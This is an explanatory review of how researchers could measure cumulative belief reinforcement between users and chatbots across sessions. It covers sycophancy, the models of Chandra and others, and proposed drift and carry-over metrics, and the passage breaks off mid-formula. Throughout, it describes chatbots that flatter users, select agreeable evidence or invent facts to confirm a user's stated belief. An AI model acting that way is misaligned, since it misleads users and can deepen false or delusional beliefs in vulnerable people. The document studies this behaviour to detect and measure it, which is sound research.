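# Measuring cumulative belief reinforcement between users and chatbots over weeks of conversation

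## What a belief loop between a user and a chatbot is

In a belief loop, a user's expressions of a belief lead a chatbot to endorse it more, and that endorsement strengthens the user's belief. This can happen because a chatbot built on a large language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including what the user has asserted. Researchers took up the idea after journalists described "delusional spirals", episodes in which a user becomes increasingly confident of a highly implausible belief during long chatbot use. "Delusional spiral" is not a diagnosis, and a belief loop can involve less extreme beliefs. *DelusionEval* (2026), a protocol for testing chatbots on real transcripts, notes that there are still few tools for detecting belief loops.

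In an invented example, a man suspects that his water bill is too high, and on Monday he asks a chatbot whether the company might be rounding meter readings up. The chatbot calls this plausible and works out how much rounding would add over a year. He replies that the figure fits his bills. The chatbot then states the rounding as fact, gives the practice a name and estimates what the whole street has lost. On Tuesday he opens a new conversation and asks how the company hides its rounding from the auditors. He has received no new bill since Monday, but his question now assumes the rounding is real, and a chatbot that simply answers it will build on that assumption.

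A turn is one message by either party. A session is one continuous conversation, separated from the next by a break, so the example has two sessions. An endorsement is a message that treats a given belief as true. The term describes the text and implies nothing about a mind behind it. Drift is a change in one direction over time in the user's belief or the chatbot's stance. Cumulative reinforcement is the strengthening of a belief that carries over from one session to the next and adds up.

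### Why agreement in one reply settles little

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not this is warranted, is the usual suspected cause of a belief loop. It is easy to find in a single reply, but that does not establish a loop. A chatbot might flatter everyone equally from the first turn. It may then influence the user, but nothing the user writes makes its endorsement stronger. A loop needs the chatbot to shift towards the user's view as well. A test of single replies would penalise the chatbot that always flatters, and might pass one that starts out sceptical and comes to agree with the user over forty turns.

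A loop can also form without sycophancy. Suppose the man reports three bills that fit his theory and leaves out nine that don't. A chatbot that responded only to the evidence in the conversation should come to favour the theory more. Every reply would be reasonable given what he had typed, but there would still be a loop, because his growing belief determines which bills he mentions.

Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, give another reason to look beyond agreement. They distinguish sycophancy from linguistic alignment, which is reusing the user's wording and syntax, and from what they call hyperpersonalised generation, which is building new material out of the user's own ideas and history. The estimate of the street's losses is an example of hyperpersonalised generation, and a chatbot could produce it in a cool tone with no praise. They also observe that writers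 on the subject use "sycophancy" loosely, for validation, elaboration, effusiveness and emotional mirroring. On early evidence, they think sycophancy may matter most of the three. They describe the convergence of the three into a spiral as a hypothesis.

### The framework of bidirectional belief amplification

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed account of the loop in *Technological folie à deux*, a perspective article in *Nature Mental Health*. They argue that chatbot tendencies and human biases together create a risk that neither would create alone, and they call the process bidirectional belief amplification.

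On the chatbot's side, they list sycophancy, role-play (adapting character and style to the conversation), anthropomimesis (human-like features that designers build in) and overcorrection (abandoning an answer too readily when the user objects). On the human side, they list confirmation bias (giving too much weight to information that fits existing beliefs), motivated reasoning (reasoning towards comfortable conclusions), anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities to a machine) and homophily (preferring like-minded company).

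Developers commonly have people rate sample replies, then adjust the model towards the replies that score well. People tend to like validation, so raters favour validating replies and the model learns to produce them. Users then return to the chatbot partly because it validates them. When a user expresses a strengthened belief in the next message, the model bases its reply partly on that message, and the reply is more favourable than the last. Not every part of this account is equally well supported. Dohnány and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to sway, and they cite one study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted belief change better than seeing it as conscious.

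A simulation illustrates the mechanism. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an employee with some degree of baseline paranoia, who opened by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and that it felt intentional. Another copy played the chatbot, using one of six personas that ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. The two talked for ten turns, and a separate copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, the chatbot's paranoia rating in one message predicted the user's rating in the next (coefficient 0.374), and the user's rating predicted the chatbot's (0.450). The statistical models controlled for the particular pairing, the position in the conversation and each party's own previous rating.

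This is evidence about text that GPT-4o-mini produces, and the researchers acknowledge that simulated users can reveal only so much about human thinking. The same model wrote both parts and graded them, so its habits could account for some of the correspondence. The researchers chose the six personas to imitate how a chatbot might come to respond after extended use, so the simulation builds in long-run adaptation rather than observing it. The ten turns also make up a single session, so they can't show what lasts until the next day.

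### The comparison with shared delusion

Folie à deux is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two closely associated people share. In the classical description, a person with a psychotic illness (the primary) passes a delusion to a healthy companion (the secondary). Current diagnostic manuals no longer list it as a separate disorder.

Commentators disagree about which roles the user and the chatbot play in the chatbot version. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, take the comparison to cast the chatbot as the primary, and they object that this attributes psychosis to a machine. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, describe a user who brings the false idea and a chatbot that validates it, which makes the user the primary. Augustin and colleagues reject both views because, they argue, no dominant partner hands over a finished delusion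 and a chatbot has no beliefs to share. Dohnány and colleagues had already largely conceded the point about belief by using "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's capacity to play a character who believes something.

The relationship between user and chatbot still resembles folie à deux in its structure. *Speaking to no one* identifies the shared features as uneven influence and isolation from correction, neither of which requires two believers. Isolation is common in the human cases. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed 42 cases from 1993 to 2005 and found social isolation in 64% of them, compared with 84% in an earlier review that went back to 1942. These are published case reports with no comparison group, so they cannot show how much isolation raises the risk, but they are a reason to ask, in any study of chatbot users, who else the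 person was talking to.

### How firmly a person holds a belief, and whether it is true

Psychiatric researchers measure several dimensions of a belief, including how firmly a person holds it (conviction), how much it occupies them (preoccupation) and how much it troubles them (distress). *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes two common instruments. The Peters Delusion Inventory lists 21 unusual beliefs and asks people to rate each one they endorse on five-point scales for conviction, preoccupation and distress. In the delusions part of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, people sum up their own core belief in a sentence, then answer six questions about it, each scored from 0 to 4. These questions also cover disruption to daily life. This format suits the study of belief loops because it follows one stated belief, though a five-point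 scale is coarse for measuring day-to-day changes.

*The neurobiology of schizotypy* distinguishes clinical delusions from harmless ones more by distress than by the number of odd beliefs. In *Dimensions of Delusions and Attribution Biases along the Continuum of Psychosis*, however, average distress varied slightly less between groups than average conviction did. Mean conviction was 3.01 among 70 people in a first episode of psychosis, 1.55 among 12 non-clinical people with psychosis-like experiences and 0.79 among 642 people at low risk. Mean distress was 2.94, 1.57 and 0.91 in the same groups.

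In chatbot use, a person can be high on one of these dimensions and low on another. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with the dials of belief*, report cases in which compulsive use does more damage than any belief. The person is in high spirits, absorbed in a grand joint project, and neglects food and sleep, but has no clearly delusional ideas. Someone who thinks they have made a great discovery may be certain of it and delighted, so a study that recorded only distress would miss them.

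A belief that a chatbot has strengthened is not necessarily a delusion. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". If a letter from the regulator would change the man's mind about his water bill, he is at worst mistaken. Nielsen and Osler think even this definition is rough, since it does not cleanly separate delusion from superstition, religious experience or conspiratorial thinking. For them, psychosis involves estrangement from the world a person shares with others as well as rigid convictions, and someone can hold an odd belief that a chatbot has reinforced without being estranged in this way. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) use the popular label in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* but state that it is not a formal clinical one. Morrin and colleagues place delusions at the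 far end of a spectrum that starts with milder and much more common shifts in conviction and preoccupation. A method that can detect only delusions will miss most of these shifts.

The man might be right that the company rounds readings up. If so, every step of the loop is the same, but he ends the week closer to the truth. Researchers therefore need to measure escalation and accuracy separately. A chatbot can also make a user's beliefs more accurate. Morrin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which conversations with an AI system durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

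Some measures combine the two. Mehta and colleagues count a message as endorsing a delusion if it expresses apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and hypotheticals. This is a sensible way to find worrying messages, but a rising count could mean that one belief is growing stronger, that the user has moved on to stranger beliefs, or just that the subject comes up more often.

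### What a demonstration needs

A study must establish the first four of these points to fully demonstrate a belief loop, and the fifth as well to support a claim about weeks of conversation.

1. The user's belief rises.
2. The chatbot's endorsement of that same belief rises.
3. Each depends on the other party's earlier messages.
4. The user's belief rises by more than it would have without the chatbot.
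5. Part of the rise is still present when the next session begins.

Even a rise in the user's belief is hard to establish from a chat log, because what people type may not match what they believe. The man may write "since the company rounds up" because it is shorter than restating his doubts. Ratings collected outside the conversation help, but repeated questions about a belief may draw attention to it.

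Mehta and colleagues distinguish four ways that earlier messages can influence later ones. The chatbot's messages can influence the user's (reinforcement), and the user's can influence the chatbot's (mirroring). The user's messages can also influence the user's own later messages (entrenchment), and the chatbot's can influence its own (self-consistency). A loop requires mutual dependence, so it needs both reinforcement and mirroring. Entrenchment and self-consistency alone could lead both parties to express a belief more strongly over time without either influencing the other.

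The standard statistical check is for temporal dependence, also called Granger causality, which means that one party's past messages improve the prediction of the other's later messages beyond what the other's own past predicts. Mehta and colleagues call it necessary for causal influence but not sufficient. Suppose the man is sleeping badly and growing suspicious of everyone, and his messages show this only in part. A chatbot reply that matches his tone may contain information about his state that a crude label on his own message missed. The reply would then help predict his next message even if it hadn't influenced him.

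The comparison with life without the chatbot is, I think it is fair to say, where most of the dispute lies.

Mehta and colleagues point out that the user's delusion might have developed in much the same way whatever the chatbot replied. Research on folie à deux faced the same problem. Arnone and colleagues found further psychiatric diagnoses in 29% of the secondaries in their own review and 89% in the earlier one, and they suggest that closeness to the primary may only have affected the timing of an illness that was coming anyway. Causation can also run in the other direction. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then makes their condition worse.

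Nielsen and Osler also argue that if chatbots could produce psychosis from nothing, their wide use should have caused a visible increase in clinical cases. This is some evidence against a large effect on psychosis, but very little against a small drift in ordinary beliefs, because such a drift would never reach a clinic.

"Without the chatbot" is ambiguous, because the man might otherwise have dropped the matter or found a forum full of people with the same suspicion. A comparison with no chatbot measures the effect of using one, while the effect of how it replies has to be measured against a chatbot that replies differently. A sceptical chatbot is not necessarily harmless either, since contradicting a delusion often fails to weaken it, as Mehta and colleagues note.

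Carry-over is the part of a change that is still present when the next session begins. Suppose the man's conviction, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 30 to 50 on Monday evening. If he starts Tuesday at 45, then 15 of the 20 points have carried over, and a second session can add to them. If he starts at 30 again, the chatbot could move him by 20 points every night for a month and the changes would not accumulate. A change on the chatbot's side can also carry over, either because a memory feature supplies material from earlier sessions or because the user restates the conclusion in the first message.

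Beasley (2026), in *Folie à deux as a cusp catastrophe in coupled active inference*, makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model of two people. Influence has a fast component, the extra weight one person temporarily gives the other's word, which disappears when they separate, and a slow component, a change in the person's underlying expectations, which persists. The model predicts quick recovery after separation if the fast component dominates, slow recovery if the slow one does, and no recovery from separation alone if both people were independently ill. Beasley tested the model in computer simulations, not on patients, but a break from a chatbot allows a similar observation. Morrin and colleagues advise clinicians to record what happens when someone stops using the chatbot for a while, because conviction sometimes weakens and sometimes doesn't. A belief that outlasts the break meets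 the carry-over requirement, but it may have lasted because of the earlier conversations or because of an illness that now sustains it without them.

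## What mathematical models of the loop predict

A mathematical model can show how strong each influence in a belief loop would have to be for a belief to grow, and therefore what researchers should measure, but not whether its assumptions hold for real people. The best-known model is in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, Konigsberg (2026) reproduced and extended its main result in *The Sycophancy Externality*.

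### The model of Chandra and colleagues

A user is unsure which of two hypotheses is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. The first is true, but the user initially gives it a 50% probability. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices one of the two opinions at random, in proportion to her belief. If she gives the falsehood a 70% chance, she voices it 70% of the time.
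2. The chatbot draws two facts that she can't see. Each favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the falsehood with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one fact.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The third step depends on the sycophancy rate, π, which runs from 0 to 1. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply most raises the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, inventing a fact if neither real one would do this. Otherwise it picks one of the two real facts at random and reports it truthfully. The rule itself does not favour the falsehood over the truth.

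Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, starting with a naive user, who assumes every reply comes from an impartial chatbot. Spirals were very rare at π = 0, significantly more common at π = 0.1, and occurred in half of conversations at π = 1. Konigsberg ran 5,000 conversations of 50 rounds at each setting and found rates of 44.5% at π = 0.8 and 50.6% at π = 1.

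### Why the naive user spirals

A reply that favours the falsehood has probability 3/5 if the falsehood is true and 2/5 if it isn't, so it multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A reply that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. The total change in odds therefore depends only on how many more replies favour one side than the other. If the user starts from even odds, a lead of eleven replies for the falsehood gives odds of about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. A lead of twelve, the smallest that takes the user past 99%, gives about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

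With an impartial chatbot, 40% of rounds favour the falsehood, so the user drifts towards the truth. The chance that rounds favouring the falsehood ever outnumber those favouring the truth by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

At π = 0.8, the chatbot favours the falsehood in 48% of rounds while the user is undecided (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4) and in 88% once she is certain of it. The tipping point is 52.5% belief in the falsehood, above which the average reply pushes her further towards it. A single validating reply takes her past that point, from 50% to 60%. At π = 0.5 the tipping point is 60%. Below π = 1/6 there is no tipping point, and the extra spirals come from chance runs of replies favouring the falsehood, which the chatbot makes somewhat more likely.

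The chatbot in these runs is equally sycophantic from start to finish, but it endorses the falsehood more often over time because the user voices it more often. Sycophancy scores for individual replies would therefore stay flat while the loop ran.

### Random errors, true facts and forewarned users

To separate the loop's effect from that of plain misinformation, Chandra and colleagues built a second chatbot that fabricates just as often but at random, regardless of what the user has said. It also caused spirals, though fewer at every positive value of π. At π = 1, the belief of a user talking to this chatbot follows a random walk, and the standard formula gives about a 23% chance of passing 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for the sycophant. This is the most useful comparison in the model because the two chatbots differ only in whether the user's opinion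 affects the reply.

A third chatbot is sycophantic but can report only true facts. Both facts favour the truth in 36% of rounds (0.6 × 0.6), so when the user voices the falsehood, the chatbot can find a true fact that supports her in the other 64%. An impartial chatbot would have supported her in only 40%. On average, the sycophantic chatbot's true statements therefore push her towards her false belief, whereas the impartial chatbot's would push her away from it.

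The same chatbot can nearly always support a user who voices the truth, and it favours the falsehood in only 16% of those rounds. For a user at exactly 50%, the 64% and 16% rates average to 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. The chatbot does more harm than an impartial one only when she leans towards the falsehood, and even at π = 1 its replies don't push her away from the truth on average until she is about 71% sure of the falsehood. In the simulations, this chatbot caused fewer spirals than the fabricating one, but significantly more than an impartial one, even at π = 0.1.

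In the last variant, an informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates π during the conversation. If she concludes that π is high, she discounts the replies and stays near 50%. Informed users still spiralled significantly more often than the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate fell, because constant flattery is easy to detect. Informed users did worse with a chatbot that could report only true facts than with one that could fabricate them, probably because selected truths are harder to detect statistically.

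These results support the claim that a warning doesn't eliminate spirals, but the remaining effect is small. PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that the chart axis for informed users ends at 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%. In Konigsberg's runs, fewer than 0.2% of informed users spiralled at any value of π. The naive user is an "ideal Bayesian" only in how she calculates her updates. She holds a false belief about how the chatbot chooses its replies, and correcting it removes most of the risk of spiralling in the model.

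### Growing certainty with no change in the average

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a milder form of sycophancy, in which the chatbot gives evidence that would be typical if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than the most flattering evidence available. They prove that individual users become increasingly certain, while the average belief across many such users stays the same.

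Chandra's likelihoods can illustrate the proof with a group of users who each think the falsehood is 60% likely to be true. They voice it 60% of the time, and the reply then favours it with probability 3/5. They voice the truth 40% of the time, and the reply then favours the falsehood with probability 2/5. Overall, 52% of replies favour the falsehood. A user's belief in the falsehood rises to 69.2% if the reply favours it and falls to 50% if not, so the group's average stays at 60%. Given enough rounds, however, about 60% of these users would become nearly certain of the falsehood and the rest nearly certain of the truth. With Chandra's fully sycophantic chatbot, the group's average would rise to 61.5% after one round.

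A study that compared only group averages could therefore miss the milder loop completely. A test of whether belief changes are predictable could also miss it, because these changes average out to zero.

Batista and Griffiths tested part of this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess and rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them three more numbers. When the researchers instructed the model to choose numbers that fitted the participant's guess, confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points. When they left the choice to the model, it rose by 5.4 points. When participants got random even numbers, it fell by 56.8 points. In that group 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who had the uninstructed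 model.

In the random-number group, 16.1% of participants gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose numbers fitted their guesses. The missing ratings are too few to explain a gap of 66 points. The experiment is good evidence that selecting agreeable examples keeps people confident, but it can't show carry-over because the median participant took only 5.4 minutes. Participants could also change their guess between rounds, so their confidence scores don't always refer to the same belief.

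### How much depends on the assumptions

The user in Chandra's model considers the same yes-or-no question throughout. The man with the water bill first asked whether the company rounds up, then how it hides the rounding, and the model covers only the first question. In the model, the user also receives a new, independent piece of evidence in every round. A real chatbot may repeat one argument in ten wordings, and how far that moves someone depends on whether they notice the repetition.

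Some real people could be less vulnerable to spiraling than the ideal user, whom Chandra and colleagues present as an upper limit on human robustness. Theories covered in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* do trace delusions to departures from optimal Bayesian updating, in particular to the relative weight a person gives new evidence and existing beliefs, but people can depart from the optimum in either direction. A user who gives each reply twice its proper weight needs six net validations to pass 99%, and one who gives it half needs 23.

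The user in Chandra's model gets no outside evidence, which would make a large difference. If she is already certain of the falsehood and voices it every round, a fully sycophantic chatbot that sticks to true facts pushes her towards it by an average of 0.28 net validations per round (64% minus 36%). One randomly chosen true fact from elsewhere pushes her back by 0.20, so two such facts for every chatbot reply would reverse the drift. If the chatbot can make up facts, she would need more than five.

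Friends are a less dependable corrective. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) simulated a network of people who each talk to a sycophantic chatbot and also drift towards their neighbours' opinions. The network stayed in the false belief when it had no informed members, but escaped when a few well-connected people moved steadily towards the truth and ignored everyone else. Friends help in this model only if some of them have better information. Other models extend the idea to lock-in across a whole population.

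Konigsberg's extension follows influence from the user to a friend who talks with her for ten rounds afterwards. When the user's chatbot had been fully sycophantic, the friend's average confidence in the truth ended 11.4 percentage points lower than when the chatbot had been impartial. The gap was still 9.8 points when the user was informed. At π = 1 the chatbot's replies contain no information about the truth and favour neither side overall, so a friend who starts at 50% will on average end at 50%. The 11.4 points are what the friend would have learned from a user whose chatbot had been impartial, so Konigsberg's term for the effect, "contagion", is misleading here.

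Forgetting is the most serious omission for a claim about weeks of conversation. Chandra's user loses nothing between rounds, and the rounds could all take place in one afternoon. Suppose she has daily sessions, each adding three net validations to a running total. Her belief passes 99% in the fourth session if she keeps the whole total overnight, and in the eleventh if she keeps three-quarters of it. If she keeps half, her belief never passes 99%, because the total levels off at six and her belief at 92%.

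Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, build a form of forgetting into their equations. They represent belief by H, the logarithm of the odds on the falsehood, so that H = 0 means undecided. For a user with no prior leaning, and leaving outside evidence aside, belief changes at the rate

dH/dt = gH − 2r sinh H

Here g is the strength of the feedback (Ghosh and colleagues write it as a), and r sets how strongly the user drifts back towards indecision. The function sinh H is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when H is large. The feedback strength is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery, so there is no loop if either is zero.

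When g is below 2r, any leaning fades. Above that threshold, even a slight leaning grows until the pull back towards indecision balances the feedback. Belief settles at about 90% when feedback is twice the threshold, and reaches 99% only when feedback is nearly eleven times the threshold. A user who forgets can therefore be in a loop without ever approaching the certainty that defines a catastrophic spiral. Ghosh and colleagues chose their values for illustration, and their unit of time could be a minute or a month, so the model can't be used to predict how long these changes take.

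### A simple loop across sessions

Two equations are enough to show the same threshold from one session to the next:

next session's user belief = a × belief + c × endorsement

next session's endorsement = d × endorsement + e × belief

Both quantities are distances above the level the user or the chatbot would return to if left alone. The four coefficients correspond to entrenchment (a), reinforcement (c), self-consistency (d) and mirroring (e), the pathways distinguished by Mehta and colleagues. They have estimated such coefficients from real chat logs, message by message.

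Suppose a and d are both below 1, so that belief and endorsement each fade without the other. If belief stayed at some level B, endorsement would settle at eB/(1 − d). That would add ceB/(1 − d) to belief each session, while fading would remove (1 − a)B. Belief grows in the long run only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means that

c × e > (1 − a)(1 − d)

With a = 0.9, c = 0.1 and e = 0.3, c × e is 0.03. If the chatbot keeps most of its stance between sessions (d = 0.8), the right-hand side is 0.02 and the loop grows, eventually by about 3% a session. If each session starts fresh (d = 0), the right-hand side is 0.1 and the loop fades. The user and the size of the mutual influence are the same in both cases. The table shows what happens to a belief that starts 10 points above its resting level, with a chatbot that has not yet endorsed it.

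| Session | Belief when d = 0.8 | Belief when d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 11 | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| 17 | 10.3 | 3.1 |

The two cases are indistinguishable for the first three sessions. In the case where the belief eventually grows, it first falls until the sixth session, because endorsement takes time to build up, and doesn't pass its starting level until the seventeenth. Researchers who ran seven daily sessions would record a decline and could easily conclude that there was no loop.

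Evidence that the user and chatbot influence each other is therefore not enough to show growth. In the simulated dialogues of Dohnány and colleagues, the two coefficients for mutual influence correspond to c and e from one message to the next. Their product is 0.168, so there would be growth only if (1 − a)(1 − d) were less than 0.168. Mehta and colleagues make the same point in words, writing that the exchange tends to damp itself if the influence of delusional messages decays faster than new ones arrive.

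*Feedback dynamics in Politics* (2025) fits a linear model to a similar loop, between the tone of politicians' posts and the engagement those posts receive, and checks which parameter values would make the loop settle or grow. The estimates fall in the range where it settles smoothly, so tone and engagement do feed back on each other, but without escalating.

A linear model of the loop can't stay accurate for long, because belief has a ceiling. Its coefficients may also change. In a model by Gallacher that Ghosh and colleagues summarise, the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied. This would raise e in the two equations over time, so a loop that fades at first could later start to grow.

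### What researchers would have to estimate

The models differ in detail, but they point to much the same quantities.

- How much more often does the chatbot support a belief when the user voices it than when the user voices the opposite? In Chandra's model the figures are 64% and 16% for a fully sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts, and 40% in both cases for an impartial one. Ghosh and colleagues suggest opening several separate conversations from near-indecision, with slight leanings, and checking whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence.
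- How far does one endorsement move the user? Chandra's model fixes this at a factor of 1.5 in the odds. For real people it requires belief ratings before and after a session.
- How much of the change remains when the next session begins, and how quickly does the belief fade if there is no next session?
- Does the chatbot's endorsement persist in a new session if the user doesn't restate the belief?
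- What does the user hear about the question from other sources?

Existing sycophancy scores give only a rough answer to the first question. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a plausible range for π, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues. According to Batista and Griffiths, those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. That rate is different from the probability that a chatbot will choose its evidence to suit a user's theory about vaccines or water bills.

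The third and fourth quantities need the most precision, because small differences in persistence change the outcome. With c × e = 0.03 and d = 0.8, the loop grows if a is above 0.85 and fades if it is below. A study would therefore have to distinguish a user who keeps 90% of a change between sessions from one who keeps 80%.

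## Measures that separate drift from agreement in a single reply

Ana and Ben, two neighbours of the man with the water bill, share his suspicion that the company rounds readings up. Each discusses it with a chatbot in six weekly sessions. A researcher records the percentage of the chatbot's replies that endorse the suspicion, and asks Ana and Ben before and after every session to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to be true. The table gives invented results.

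| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's chatbot: endorsement (%) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ana's confidence before | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ana's confidence after | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ben's chatbot: endorsement (%) | 20 | 32 | 44 | 56 | 68 | 80 | 50 |
| Ben's confidence before | 30 | 38 | 46 | 54 | 62 | 70 | 50 |
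| Ben's confidence after | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 | 80 | 60 |

Both chatbots endorse the theory in half of their replies on average, and every session raises the user's confidence by 10 points, so a one-session experiment would find the same effect on Ana as on Ben. But Ana's confidence returns to 50 before each weekly session, while Ben starts each session 8 points higher than the last, and his chatbot's endorsement rate rises by 12 points from one session to the next.

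Real chatbots can agree with users more often in one kind of conversation than in another, yet drift toward them less often. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user (a language model instructed to play a person) talked to 13 chatbots for five turns at a time on 38 topics. The median chatbot took the user's side, whichever side that was, on 79% of topics when the user argued a case and on 50% when the user pressed for the chatbot's opinion. But in a sample that a language model judged turn by turn, only 36.3% of the arguments drifted from not matching the user's side to matching it, compared with 51.0% of the conversations where the user pressed for an opinion. The chatbots had already taken the user's side by the first reply in 41% of the arguments and 22% of the other conversations, so fewer arguments had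 room to drift. Among conversations that did have room, the drift rates work out to be similar, at about 62% for arguments and 65% for the others.

### What to record about the user

A 0–100 rating is the most direct measure of belief and can register a change as small as Ben's 8 points. Each rating should refer to the same sentence, preferably in the person's own words, as in the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales. Otherwise Ben may rate "the company rounds up" one week and "the company hides its rounding" the next.

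Ratings must also come at the right times. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants rated the chatbot after a conversation on several kinds of support, including certainty. Such ratings can be used to compare chatbots, but they don't measure how far anyone's belief moved or how much of that change remained a week later. Researchers should also expect no change in many sessions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants changed their numerical opinion ratings in only about 37% of discussions, which averaged 3.4 exchanges.

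The Peters Delusion Inventory covers a wider range of unusual beliefs, 21 in all, but is poorly suited to weekly measurement. Many items ask whether a person ever feels a certain way, for example that things in magazines were written especially for them, and someone who answers "yes" is unlikely to change to "no" within a month.

The usual scoring is also a problem. *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style* describes a conviction rating from 1 ("don't believe it's true") to 5 ("believe it is absolutely true"), with a total over all 21 items from 0 to 105. Someone who holds four beliefs at 3 scores 12. If those four weaken to 2 and the person picks up three new beliefs, also at 2, the score rises to 14 although no belief has become firmer. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* adds average ratings per endorsed belief to avoid this. But an average can fall when no belief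 has weakened. If a person with four beliefs at 4 adds one at 1, the average drops to 3.4. For a belief loop, it is better to track the rating of the individual item.

Preoccupation and distress need their own repeated ratings, because Ben's conviction could level off at 70 while he spends more and more of his evenings on the theory.

Behaviour outside the chat is a useful check because it doesn't depend on how someone uses a rating scale. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) coded 185 reports and found loss of sleep in 15.7% and compulsive chatbot use in 13.0%. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across the coded features, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may leave sleep out of their reports, so the true share could well be higher. A diary or sleep tracker would avoid that omission, though lost sleep may come before a belief as well as after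 it.

Labels on the user's messages are a weak substitute for any of these measures, since what people type may not match what they believe. Ben may even stop asserting the theory once he takes it for granted.

### What to record about the chatbot

The endorsement rate is the number of replies in which the chatbot treats the belief as true, divided by the number in which the belief comes up. Dividing by all replies would lower the rate in any week when Ben also asked about unrelated things, such as recipes. Even with the right denominator, the rate can rise just because Ben starts phrasing his questions as if the belief were true.

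Measuring escalation partly accounts for this. The researcher scores each message for how strongly it asserts the belief, for example from 0 (rejects it) to 4 (treats it as certain and adds new claims), and subtracts the user's score from the score of the reply. If Ben writes that the company might be rounding (1) and the chatbot replies that it probably is (2), the reply escalates by 1. When endorsement rises but average escalation stays at zero, the chatbot's assertions are strengthening only as much as Ben's. Tests with simulated users already use scores for such features of the text, including DelusionScore and the Spiral-Bench rubric.

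The cleanest measure is a fixed probe, a question asked in the same words at every session. The researcher should ask it in a copy of the conversation, so that the answer doesn't influence the real one, and also in a fresh chat with no history. The difference between the two answers reflects the user's history with the chatbot. A change in the fresh-chat answer must have another cause, usually a change to the product.

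*SPASM* (2026) uses fixed probes to test whether a simulated client stays in character. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures the distance from the client's first answer, and takes the area under the curve of distances as cumulative drift. The same method would work on a chatbot, with two drawbacks. Distance has no direction, so a chatbot that grows more sceptical can score the same as one that grows more credulous. The area also doesn't separate an early jump from continuing drift. Measured in points of endorsement, the area for Ben's chatbot is 150, while a chatbot that jumped from 20% to 50% after the first session and then stayed there would score 135.

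### Six measures of drift

The simplest measure is the slope of a straight line through the sessions:

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t is the session number, y_t is the rating or rate in that session, and the bars mark averages. The slope is 0 for Ana's chatbot, 12 for Ben's, and 8 for Ben's confidence before each session. The slope measures the average rate of change but doesn't show whether the change was gradual or sudden. A chatbot that endorsed the theory in 20% of replies for three sessions and in 80% for the next three would have a slope of 15.4, steeper than Ben's, although the whole increase happened in one jump.

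Short series also give imprecise slopes. If the researcher labels 20 replies per session, chance alone moves each session's rate by about 11 points, which gives the slope over six sessions a standard error of 2.7 points a session. Ben's slope of 12 points a session is easy to distinguish from chance, but a slope of 3 would be hard to distinguish. With twelve sessions, the standard error falls to 0.9.

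Carry-over is easiest to compare between people as a fraction:

carry-over = (next start − this start) / (this end − this start)

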